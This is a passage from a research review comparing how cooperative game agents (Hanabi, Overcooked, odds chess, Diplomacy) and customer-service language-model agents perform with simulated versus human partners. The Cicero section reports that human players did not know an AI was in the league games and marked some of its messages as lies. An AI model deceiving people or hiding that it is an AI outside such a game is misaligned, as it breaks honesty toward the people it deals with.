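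However, all these partners are programs. In the main experiment, the look-ahead agent had an exact copy of its partner, which the organisers of the Hanabi challenge prevent by keeping their human proxies private. Maia may also play less like a human in positions that a much stronger teammate has created. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked this in another team of Maia and Leela. Maia still favoured captures and checks, as people do. People are also known to avoid moving pieces backwards, but Maia avoided such moves no more than Leela did.

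Hamade and colleagues suggest tests with human players as a natural next step. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 lines of chess research from 2023 to 2026 and found that collaboration between people and AI was still among the less explored topics. The reversal is well established for Leela and Maia, but its size with human partners is unknown.

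### Engines that give people a head start

Strong engines have played many more games against people than alongside them. To make games against people competitive, the engine can give *odds* by starting without one of its pieces. A perfect opponent would then win whatever the engine did, so an engine that assumes perfect replies has little basis for choosing between moves.

A contributor to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), a forum discussion, describes a position where Black can either give up a rook or allow a brilliant checkmating combination. Both options lose against perfect play. But a grandmaster will almost certainly win with an extra rook and might miss the combination, so allowing the combination is the better choice.

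Leela's developers have changed the engine to exploit such mistakes. In 2023 they added a setting called *contempt*, which adjusts the predicted chances of a win, draw or loss for the difference in rating between the players. Contempt worked less well as the engine gave up more material. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the team then trained networks further on knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human play. One of these networks won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 in an unofficial knight-odds match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

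*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the engine searches the opponent's replies. An ordinary search tries the replies and chooses the strongest one more and more often. Search-contempt does this only for a fixed number of visits to each position, then keeps choosing replies in the same proportions. Suppose that at the limit it has tried a strong reply 4 times and a tempting mistake 6 times. If the engine always loses after the strong reply and wins 80% of the time after the mistake, the search values the engine's move at $0.6\times0.8=48\%$. With more visits, an ordinary search would move that value towards zero.

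Joshi tested both searches without a queen against a fixed opponent. The table shows the percentage of wins:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4 | 36.8 |
| 800 | 35.3 | 57.8 |
| 20,000 | 25.4 | 81.7 |

With ordinary search, searching 20,000 positions instead of 800 made the engine worse at odds chess, because it increasingly played as if the opponent would find the best replies. With search-contempt, the extra search improved the engine's own moves while the simulated opponent stayed fallible. Joshi reports that search-contempt also raised the ratings of Leela's odds-playing programs by about 150 points against people online. If two players were otherwise equal, a gain of that size would raise one player's expected score from 50% to about 70%.

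The results against people are impressive, but they include no ordinary engines for comparison. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost one blitz match to Leela 14–2 at knight odds and another 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. The developers had upgraded Leela's hardware for the rook match, so the two results don't show exactly how much the larger handicap helped him.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026), by grandmaster Larry Kaufman, describes a harder test. Leela played without its queen, and its opponents gave up only a knight. The first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games would win $300. With about three minutes per player per game, Leela scored more than 86% over the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and titled players played more than 400 games at the new limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, one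 of the world's strongest blitz players, had a winning score, 20 points to 14.

Leela often kept the position blocked, so opponents had to give back material to make progress, and beating it took more than 70 moves on average. This style works well in fast games, and Kaufman expects Leela's results to get worse with every extra minute. Practice may also help its opponents, since Xiong had a losing score on his first day. But even slow games may no longer be safe for the human player. Nineteen strong players faced Leela's odds programs in games with 90 minutes each, mostly at rook odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concluded afterwards that an extra rook no longer guarantees a master a win.

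## Experiments with human partners

In most of the trials below, the agent that scored highest with artificial partners also scored highest with people. Self-play scores predicted performance with people less well. The evidence on how the other agents rank is weaker, because the trials are small and some leave out the comparisons needed to rank them.

### People in the Overcooked kitchens

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent by pairing them first with their human proxy and then with people. One kind learned by self-play, and another learned in a population of three agents that trained with each other. The third, here called the human-aware agent, learned a best response to a model trained to imitate human play.

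When paired with the proxy, the human-aware agent scored highest. The clone, which the researchers also tested as an agent, generally came second, ahead of the self-play and population agents. Both of those scored very well when paired with copies of themselves.

A further test with planning programs showed how much performance can depend on the model of the human partner. A program that computed the best joint plan for both cooks scored higher in self-play than the learning agents did. With the proxy it fell far short of what was achievable, apparently in large part because it planned for a partner who moved as efficiently as possible. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did well. When the researchers gave it the clone as its model instead, it did much worse, because the two cooks got stuck repeating the same moves and neither ever took a random action that might have broken the loop.

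Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its lead over both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01) was statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good.

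The agents ranked in the same order with people as with the proxy, but the human-aware agent's advantage was smaller. The human-aware agent had no clear lead in the two kitchens where its clone was a very poor model of human play. In some of the other kitchens, people scored higher with the human-aware agent than with another person.

Carroll and colleagues' results show that self-play agents scored lower with new partners than in self-play. But the researchers don't report a self-play score for the finished human-aware agent, so the results can't show whether the two kinds of agent ranked differently in self-play than with people. The agents tested with people also differed slightly from those tested with human proxies, because the researchers improved the training settings after the human trial and repeated only the proxy tests.

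The result with people also depends on which games count. Some participants hardly tried to cook, and instead watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these people, who knew that their partner was an AI, wanted to find out what would break it. The main analysis leaves out 41 games because of such behaviour or technical faults. When the researchers put the uncooperative games back, the lead over the population agent remained significant, but the lead over the self-play agent no longer was (p = .06). (The paper gives p < .01 for the overall difference among the three agents in the fuller data, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to about .02.)

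Leaving out these games is reasonable if the question is how well agents play with people who want to make soup. But an agent's behaviour may affect whether people cooperate. Someone whose partner keeps blocking their way may give up on the soup and start experimenting, and excluding that game would hide a fault in the agent.

In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for a soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen, self-play and population agents usually kept moving in one direction and repeatedly collided with the person until the person gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

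Strouse and colleagues ran a larger trial of Fictitious Co-Play in 2021, with 114 people from Prolific, a site that recruits participants for research. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a series of agents and said after every second game which of the last two partners they preferred. The agents included a Fictitious Co-Play agent, a self-play agent, an agent from a population that learned together, and a best response to a human clone.

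Fictitious Co-Play did best with people, ahead of each of the other methods (p < .001), as it had with the human proxy, new self-play agents and untrained agents. The best response to a clone beat the self-play agent with people, as it had with the proxy. Fictitious Co-Play also did better with people when its training partners included early copies, a change that had more than doubled its deliveries with the proxy.

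This result is good evidence that the proxy identified the best of these agents, but it isn't a fair comparison between artificial training partners and human data. The researchers recorded only five games between people in each kitchen and divided them between the clone used in training and the proxy, whereas Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 games per kitchen. An agent trained as a best response to a more accurate clone might have done better.

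People often stood still, which probably helps explain Fictitious Co-Play's success. Its agents had learned to work around motionless partners by training with untrained agents, whereas self-play agents rarely meet such partners. Fictitious Co-Play's agents also used the two cooking pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. These results are consistent with Gessler and colleagues' objection that Overcooked mainly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar positions.

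### People and programs in Hanabi

Hanabi offers a better test of conventions, and its self-play and human scores differ more sharply. A survey in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* collects published scores for two-player games, including four programs that had played with people:

| Program | Self-play | Cross-play | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
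| The same self-play method without Other-Play | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Implicature AI | 18.9 | – | about 15 |
| Intentional | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The first two rows come from the human trial of Other-Play, in which a small group of people played one game with each agent. The agents scored almost the same in self-play, but Other-Play was 6.6 points ahead with people. It also led in cross-play, by 1.4 points in these rows and by 4.4 in the averages Hu and colleagues report for all their trained agents. Cross-play therefore ranked the two agents correctly but understated the difference with people. However, the trial used only two shuffles of the deck, so an unusual deal could have affected the scores considerably.

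In self-play, the ordinary self-play agent scores 11.4 points more than the rule-based program Intentional, but with people it scores 5.8 points less.

These scores come from separate experiments with different players, and the survey warns against comparing them too directly. The scoring rules may also differ. Fukushima and colleagues calculated that people averaged 12.1 points with Intentional under the official rule, so the 15.0 figure probably includes cards placed before a team lost its third life. But even 12.1 is higher than the self-play agent's 9.2, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on the rule.

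The same paper reports a new trial comparing Other-Play with SmartBot. The researchers, mostly from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, had developed neither program. They expected people to do better with Other-Play and to prefer it because its training, unlike SmartBot's rules, was meant for unfamiliar partners.

Twenty-nine people each played a practice game, then three games with one program and three with the other. They didn't know which program was which, and the order varied between participants. They rated each game on seven-point scales and compared the two partners at the end. Each person received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer won another $50.

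The game scores showed no significant difference between the programs (p = .71). That doesn't mean that the programs were equally good, because individual results varied widely. For ten people, the three-game totals with the two partners differed by at least 17 points. For five of these ten the difference was at least 28, and for one it was 57. Even if the other 19 people had scored exactly the same with both programs, the root-mean-square difference would be at least

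$$\sqrt{\frac{57^2+4\times 28^2+5\times 17^2}{29}}\approx 16.4$$

points, or about 5.5 per game. If the average difference is near zero, its standard error is then at least $5.5/\sqrt{29}\approx 1.0$ points per game, and a 95% interval extends at least 2 points in each direction. (The researchers' model allowed for practice, so it may have been somewhat more precise than this simple average.) In self-play, Other-Play scores 24.1 and SmartBot 23.0. The trial was too small to tell whether a lead of that size had survived, disappeared or reversed.

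People's opinions were much clearer. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and considered it the better and more reliable player. One participant complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Only mental workload showed no clear difference between the two. Some people reported little effort with Other-Play because they had given up cooperating with it, so a low workload was not always a good sign.

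Three people scored 24 out of 25 in at least one game with Other-Play, but all three still chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced players rated Other-Play much more harshly than the ten less experienced players did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. Experienced Hanabi players also often agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards. Other-Play assumes a partner who has prepared to play with strangers, which doesn't describe these players well.

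### Later trials with more kitchens and methods

Two papers from 2025 report the human trial of TALENTS, the agent that keeps revising its estimate of the partner's type. The trial compared it with two other agents trained to work with new partners. The first was a plain best response to a population of artificial partners. The second, GAMMA, trains with extra partners produced by a generative model of such a population.

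*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* gives scores with new artificial partners for agents that trained on the kind of population used in the human trial. Each population member had learned to prefer or avoid particular tasks, such as washing plates. The three kitchens below are the ones in which people also played:

| Agent | Open | Hallway | Forced Coordination |
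|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 842 | 643 | 57 |
| GAMMA | 574 | 513 | 48 |
| Plain best response | 470 | 454 | 79 |

TALENTS came first in two kitchens, and the plain best response came first in Forced Coordination. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests, with results averaged over three training populations. In those tests, the plain best response's lead in Forced Coordination was statistically significant.

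The human trial recruited 119 people through Prolific and a similar site. Each person was assigned to one kitchen and played a four-minute game there with each of the three agents, in random order. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with GAMMA or the plain best response (p < .05). People also rated TALENTS higher for trust and fluency (how smoothly the team worked together), but these differences were significant only against the plain best response.

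The trial therefore confirms the overall winner, but the reported comparison combines the three kitchens, so it doesn't show whether the plain best response kept its lead in Forced Coordination. If people's scores there were also about a tenth of those in the other kitchens, a reversal in that kitchen would hardly affect the combined result.

The analyses also included fewer than 119 people. The researchers removed inactive players and the survey answers of people who failed attention checks. The reported degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data entered each test, suggest that about 86 people contributed to the score comparison and 64 to the ratings, assuming a standard analysis of this design. With about 20 to 30 people in each kitchen, separate results for each kitchen would have been imprecise.

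Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, compared seven methods. Their own method, state blocking, trains some partners with a penalty for getting close to particular situations, such as standing in a certain part of the kitchen. These partners have to find other ways to cook, and the agent learns to work with both these partners and copies of itself.

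The table averages the paper's scores over four kitchens. It leaves out the fifth, Asymmetric Advantages, where most pairs do well and ordinary self-play agents scored 500 with themselves and 499 with each other. MEP is a population method that rewards its members for behaving differently from one another.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 257 | 225 |
| Ordinary self-play | 225 | 68 |
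| E3T | 178 | 102 |
| Cross-environment training | 155 | 132 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 154 | 160 |
| GAMMA | 125 | 132 |
| MEP | 118 | 119 |

Ordinary self-play drops from second place to last when the partners come from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play rises from fifth to second, and E3T falls from third to sixth. State blocking comes first in both tests, but the rest of the ranking without human partners depends heavily on which test the researchers choose.

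Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, one with every method in each of the five kitchens. Kang and colleagues hid the names of the methods, varied their order and used five separately trained agents per method. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, as it had with human proxies. The paper reports p < .001 for the human results. Participants also rated state blocking highest for coordination.

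State blocking therefore ranked first with copies of itself, separately trained agents, proxies and people. But the trial doesn't separate skill at cooking from skill at coordinating with strangers. An agent that cooks faster can deliver more soups with almost any partner, and state blocking also had the best self-play results. In Counter Circuit, it scored 246 with a copy of itself, while the next-best method scored 158.

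Collisions with people are a more direct sign of poor coordination, and state blocking had the fewest per soup delivered. But that rate also falls when the team delivers more soups. Ten collisions give a rate of 2 if the team delivers five soups and 2.5 if it delivers four. Collisions per minute would be easier to interpret.

Extra tuning may also account for some of state blocking's lead. Kang and colleagues chose the method's two main settings separately for each kitchen, after testing several values in cross-play, but followed the original implementations for the other methods.

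Agents with cross-environment training beat E3T by about 30 points on average in Kang and colleagues' cross-play tests, but E3T scored higher than such agents in Jha and colleagues' human trial. The two teams trained their agents separately and used different test conditions, so these results don't prove that the ranking reverses with human partners. They do suggest that one method's lead over another in cross-play may not carry over to play with people.

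Jha and colleagues' result is also unusual because their own method didn't get the highest score. Human-aware training, Fictitious Co-Play, TALENTS and state blocking all came first in trials run by the researchers who proposed them. Researchers often decide which agents to test with people after seeing the results with artificial partners, as Strouse and colleagues did. If a new method does badly with people, its inventors may also change it or never publish the trial. Published trials could therefore make results with artificial partners look like a more reliable guide to performance with people than they are.

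### Practice, pace and the choice of participants

Trials with people are expensive, so it matters how researchers assign agents to participants. Carroll and colleagues gave each person one kind of agent, so differences in skill between the groups added noise. In the later trials, each person played with several agents.

Suppose people's skill varies with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ and the results of a single person vary between games with standard deviation $\sigma_g$. If $n$ people play one game with each agent, the standard errors of the difference between two agents are

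$$\text{separate groups: }\sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_g^2)}{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{same people: }\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_g^2}{n}}$$

If both standard deviations are 20 points and $n$ is 20, the two formulas give 8.9 and 6.3 points. The design with separate groups also needs 40 people instead of 20. The second formula assumes that a skilled person gains the same number of points with either agent.

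People learn as they play, which can bias comparisons when each person plays with more than one agent. In the trial with SmartBot and Other-Play, scores were significantly higher in the second set of games than in the first (p = .009), but did not differ significantly between the two agents. If everyone had played with Other-Play second, it might have looked like the better partner simply because people had practised.

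Varying the order solves this only if both partners are equally good practice. Suppose half the people play with agent A first and gain $g_A$ points from the experience when they move on to agent B. The other half play with B first and gain $g_B$ when they move on to A. The trial then overestimates B's advantage over A by

$$\frac{g_A-g_B}{2}$$

If A has clear habits that teach people the game and B only confuses them, $g_A$ might be 4 points and $g_B$ might be 0. B would then get credit for 2 points that came from what people had learned from A. Researchers can check for this by comparing the agents in the first set alone, although that brings back the noise from comparing separate groups.

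People also learn how to play with a particular partner. In Carroll and colleagues' trial, people adapted to an agent with fixed routes by getting out of its way. A team score therefore doesn't show which partner was responsible for the team's success.

The agents might rank differently if people played with them for longer. A rigid but predictable agent may improve most as people learn its habits, while one that already adapts well to strangers may have less to gain. One-minute games mostly measure first encounters. The four-minute games with TALENTS allow more time to adapt, but nobody in that trial played a second game with the same agent.

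Differences in speed also make results with human and artificial partners harder to compare. The Overcooked game used for TALENTS runs at ten steps a second, and the agents can act at every step. People manage only three or four actions a second, so the researchers slowed the agents down for the human trial. This prevents an agent from doing well through speed alone, but it also means people played with a slower version of the agent than the artificial partners did. The researchers say the slowdown may have interfered with long-term planning. If it hurt one method more than another, the methods could rank differently in the human trial even if people behaved exactly like the artificial partners.

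Results also depend on who takes part. Online recruits are often new to the game, and Kang and colleagues attribute their lower human scores to differences in experience with Overcooked. Results from beginners are useful for an agent that will play with beginners, but they may not apply to experts, who reacted more strongly to an unreliable partner in the Hanabi trial. In that trial, by contrast, about two thirds of the participants considered themselves experienced.

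Payment can influence how people play. The TALENTS trial offered participants $7 plus up to $3 for good performance, which gave them a reason to cooperate even with an annoying partner. People who use an agent at home or at work can often ignore it or switch it off.

### Team score and willingness to play again

In the Overcooked trials, people usually preferred the agents they scored higher with. They preferred Fictitious Co-Play to all the other methods, gave TALENTS higher ratings than the plain best response, and rated state blocking highest. In one comparison from Strouse and colleagues' trial, however, people preferred the best response to a human clone over the population agent (p = .003), even though teams made about as many deliveries with each.

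Participants in that trial noticed whether a partner made room for them. Some described partners that seemed to know how to move around them, and other partners that got stuck until the participant stepped aside. A partner that gets stuck can deliver as many soups as one that doesn't if the person always steps aside in time, but it is more tiring to work with.

Scores and opinions agreed much less in the Hanabi trial. People's ratings of how well the team had played had a correlation of only about 0.28 with the game score, so the score accounts for about 8% of the variation in those ratings. Their ratings of the agent's own play had no significant correlation with the score. Players may judge a partner mainly by how it reacts to hints, and a partner can seem to ignore several hints even in a game that ends well.

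In the later experiment with 241 Hanabi players, an agent's results with other programs predicted people's preferences better than the team's score. Some tests without people may therefore help predict whether people will want to play with an agent, even if those tests predict the score poorly.

The best measure for ranking agents depends on what the agents are for. A team score may be enough if people have to work with the agent and only the result matters. If people can choose another partner, their preference affects how often the team plays. Suppose agent C earns 20 points a game and people agree to play with it half the time, while agent D earns 18 and people agree 80% of the time. If refused games earn nothing, C averages 10 points per opportunity and D averages 14.4. None of these trials measured how often people would choose to continue with an agent after the study.

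## Seven-player Diplomacy with human players

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map with 34 *supply centres*, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Before each turn, players normally negotiate in private. They then write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. If two sides have equal support, usually neither can advance, so a player without allies makes little progress. But only one player can win outright, and promises aren't binding, so allies have reason to betray each other. The *no-press* version bans messages, so players can signal only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit.

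Many games end without a winner. In the tests below that report percentage scores, a player with $C_i$ supply centres in a drawn game scores

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so an equal share among the seven players is 14.3%.

### One agent among six copies of another

Bakhtin and colleagues trained their agent, DORA, by self-play without any human games. They first tested it in a zero-sum two-player version, France against Austria. Top players could practise against DORA before their official games, but it took 87% of the points over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck. Like KataGo, DORA was still exploitable, and a program trained only to beat it won 90.5% of their games.

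For the seven-player no-press game, the researchers trained another DORA and compared it with three agents that had learned from human games. DipNet imitates human orders, SearchBot adds a search that looks one turn ahead, and the third agent started from human play and improved through self-play. Each test placed one agent among six copies of another, and the table shows the lone agent's average score in per cent. The 14.3 figures follow from symmetry, because all seven players are copies of the same agent, and were not measured in tests.

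| Lone agent | Among six DORAs | Among six SearchBots | Among six DipNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | 14.3 | 11.0 | 22.8 |
| SearchBot | 1.1 | 14.3 | 49.4 |
| Self-play from human games | 3.2 | 36.3 | 45.6 |
| DipNet | 0.0 | 0.8 | 14.3 |

Whether DORA or SearchBot scores higher depends on the other six players. Against six DORAs, another DORA would score 13 points more than SearchBot, but against six DipNets, SearchBot scores more than twice as much as DORA.

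SearchBot scored close to zero against six copies of DORA, though it did well against six copies of DipNet, which suggests that DORA is not simply a weak player. A single agent playing against six copies of another doesn't always fail either, since the agent whose training started from human games scored 36.3% against six SearchBots.

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the agents having learned different equilibria. A support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. Suppose two neighbours can attack a third player equally well with either one moving and the other supporting. If they expect different arrangements, the attack fails, just as two players score nothing when they pull different levers.

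A second DORA, trained by the same method with a different random seed, supports this explanation. Because the training was the same, its skill was probably similar to the first's. It scored 3.2% when it played alone against six copies of the first DORA, no better than the agent that started from human games. The first DORA scored 7.5% when it played alone against six copies of the second. These low scores partly reflect how well six identical agents cooperate, so they don't measure only the lone agent's quality.

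### Search that stays close to human play

An agent that only imitates people avoids unfamiliar habits but also copies their mistakes. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with search. Each player $i$ maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ is the other players' policies and $\tau_i$ is a policy cloned from human games. The sum is the divergence from that policy. It is zero if the player acts exactly like the clone, and it grows as the player favours orders that people seldom give. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the divergence costs. Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi proxies trained with a similar penalty.

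If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy chooses each action with probability

$$\pi_i(a)\;\propto\;\tau_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose a player has two options. People choose the usual one 90% of the time and the unusual one 10% of the time, but the unusual one has a higher expected score:

| Option | Clone's probability | Expected score | Probability at λ = 0.01 | Probability at λ = 0.1 |
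|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 90% | 0.20 | 6% | 85% |
| Unusual | 10% | 0.25 | 94% | 15% |

At $\lambda=0.01$, the extra 0.05 points multiply the odds of the unusual option by $e^{5}$, or about 148, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 16 to 1. At $\lambda=0.1$, they multiply the odds by only $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6, so the player still mostly does what people do.

In a real game, the expected scores also depend on what the other players do, so the search applies the penalty to everyone and updates their policies repeatedly. This corrects the agent's expectations of its partners as well as its own behaviour. If the unusual option needs an ally to give an equally unusual order, the search predicts that the ally probably won't, which lowers the option's expected score.

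Jacob and colleagues played the search against six clones and tested how well it predicted human orders in 226 recorded games. At $\lambda=0.1$, it predicted human orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. At $\lambda=0.001$, it both scored higher and predicted human orders better than a search with no penalty. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

The same idea worked in chess. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia less accurate at predicting human moves, but Jacob and colleagues used a search that stayed closer to Maia's predictions. This raised its accuracy for players rated about 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3% and made it a much stronger player. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies this kind of search to Hanabi to model players of different skill levels.

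### Diplodocus and the human tournament

Diplodocus, an agent developed at Meta in 2022, used this search during self-play training and during games. It predicted the other players' orders with a range of $\lambda$ values from 0.0001 to 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own orders with 0.0001. It therefore modelled the others as playing somewhat like people, while its own choices stayed close to a best response. One version, Diplodocus-High, trained with stronger penalties than the other, Diplodocus-Low.

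*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The players knew that one of their opponents was an AI, but not which one. The researchers paid players by the hour to discourage collusion. DORA, BRBot and the two versions of Diplodocus each played 50 games. BRBot had been trained as an approximate best response to a model that imitates human players.

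The table compares the agents' average scores with their results in an earlier test among programs. The last column ranks the 43 participants who played at least five games, using ratings that adjust for opponents' strength and the country played.

| Agent | Score among programs (%) | Score with six people (%) | Rank in tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28 | 27 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29 | 26 | 3 |
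| BRBot | 18 | 23 | 6 |
| DORA | 13 | 13 | 32 |

The agents rank in the same order in both tests, apart from the two versions of Diplodocus, which are too close to separate. But the agents in the test among programs were meant to play like people, so it was not an idealised test like self-play.

The scores from games with people have standard errors of 3 to 4 points. Diplodocus-High's lead of 14 points over DORA is nearly three times its standard error, but its lead of 4 points over BRBot could easily be due to chance. The tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The second-ranked player, a human, averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

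DORA did poorly compared with the other agents, but only slightly worse than the average person in its games. It scored 13% of the points, while the six people shared the remaining 87%, an average of 14.5% each. It did much better in the two-player version, where it beat the top players.

Three expert players also reviewed 28 anonymised games each, seven from each agent. One wrote that DORA misjudged what humans were likely to do and didn't allow for vindictiveness. Another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. BRBot instead signalled friendship to everybody, which one expert pointed out is equivalent to signalling nothing.

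All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. Two preferred Diplodocus-Low, but the third considered it "very weak" and chose Diplodocus-High. They judged recorded games, so their answers don't show how they would have felt as allies of Diplodocus.

### Cicero's games with messages

Meta's next agent, Cicero, could also negotiate. It predicted what the other players would do using regularised search and a clone that took account of their conversations as well as the board. It then chose its own orders. For the player it was talking to, it chose orders that would help Cicero and that the player might plausibly give. A language model trained on 40,408 human games turned this plan into a message. Filters removed many messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have hurt Cicero's position.

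Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, entered Cicero in 40 online league games with 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

The paper describes Cicero's score of 25.8% as more than double the human average. But scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's success also lowers its opponents' average, to $(100-25.8)/6\approx12.4\%$. Cicero scored 1.8 times an equal share among seven players.

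The league games had no comparison agent and no version of Cicero without messages, so they can't show how much negotiation contributed. Players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn, which may have hidden some of Cicero's errors. They also didn't know that an AI was in the game. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that some players in earlier no-press experiments had tried to identify the agent to attack it. This secrecy made the comparison with people fairer, but the results may not apply to an agent that people know to be artificial.

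*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested Cicero with people who knew they would face a computer. Cicero won 20 of 24 games, but each game had only two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Since the copies held 99 of the 168 places, they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. With every country, Cicero also averaged more supply centres than people did. However, identical agents usually outnumbered the people, and the tests with DORA showed that this is a difficult position for an outsider.

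By the end of a game, people's guesses about which opponents were Cicero had an F-score of 0.81, a measure that combines the share of guesses of Cicero that were right with the share of Ciceros found. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people could reliably identify Cicero. But about two thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so guessing Cicero every time would also have scored about 0.8.

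To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before negotiating, and recorded Cicero's own plans. An attempt succeeded if the other player then submitted an order the persuader had suggested that was not in their original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people. The program that detected persuasion made some errors, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

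People also trusted Cicero less than they trusted each other. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. However, the researchers' detector found that Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did, though about half of the broken commitments the detector flagged were false alarms. People also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to each other.

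Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, with messages switched on for three of them. The most useful kind of message gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, and the true effect could be zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. This suggests that Cicero won mainly through tactics. But the messages went to copies of Cicero, which were harder to persuade than people, so the test may underestimate what messages achieve with people.

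### Language models since 2025

More recent research has tested whether language models can play Diplomacy, mostly against other programs. *DipLLM* (2025) trains a language model for the no-press game and compares it with agents including Cicero by placing one agent among six copies of another. A ranking from such a test may not hold with people, because an agent's score can depend heavily on its opponents. In the earlier results, SearchBot scored 49.4% among six DipNets but 1.1% among six DORAs.

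In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), two to five agents divide the seven countries among themselves, so one agent may control several. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) allows messages and compares language models by having each play France in 20 games against the same opponents. The score rewards survival, supply centres and early wins. Using the same opponents makes the comparison fair, but the ranking may depend on which opponents are used.

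In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label the negotiation tactics in recorded games between people, then compared those tactics with the ones language models use. Further training made the models negotiate more like people, but that doesn't necessarily make them better partners, as the clone's low scores in the Hanabi challenge showed.

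## Language-model agents with simulated and real users

Testing a customer-service agent requires a customer who can explain a problem, answer questions and decide when to end the conversation. Benchmarks usually use a second language model as the customer. These simulated customers serve the same purpose as the human proxies in Hanabi and Overcooked, but most are general-purpose models following a written role.

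Tau-bench is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe how it works:

1. The simulated customer gets instructions that the agent can't see, such as to return an air purifier and have the money refunded through PayPal.
2. The customer and the agent exchange messages. The agent has tools for looking up and changing orders in a database, and it must follow the shop's policies.
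3. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the task asked for.

The agent passes only if both checks succeed. The checks are automatic and strict, but the result still depends on the customer. If the customer forgets to mention PayPal, the agent can fail without having done anything wrong.

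### The same tasks with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also ran the same tasks with 31 simulators playing the customer. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, passed 63.6% of the time with people. It passed more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

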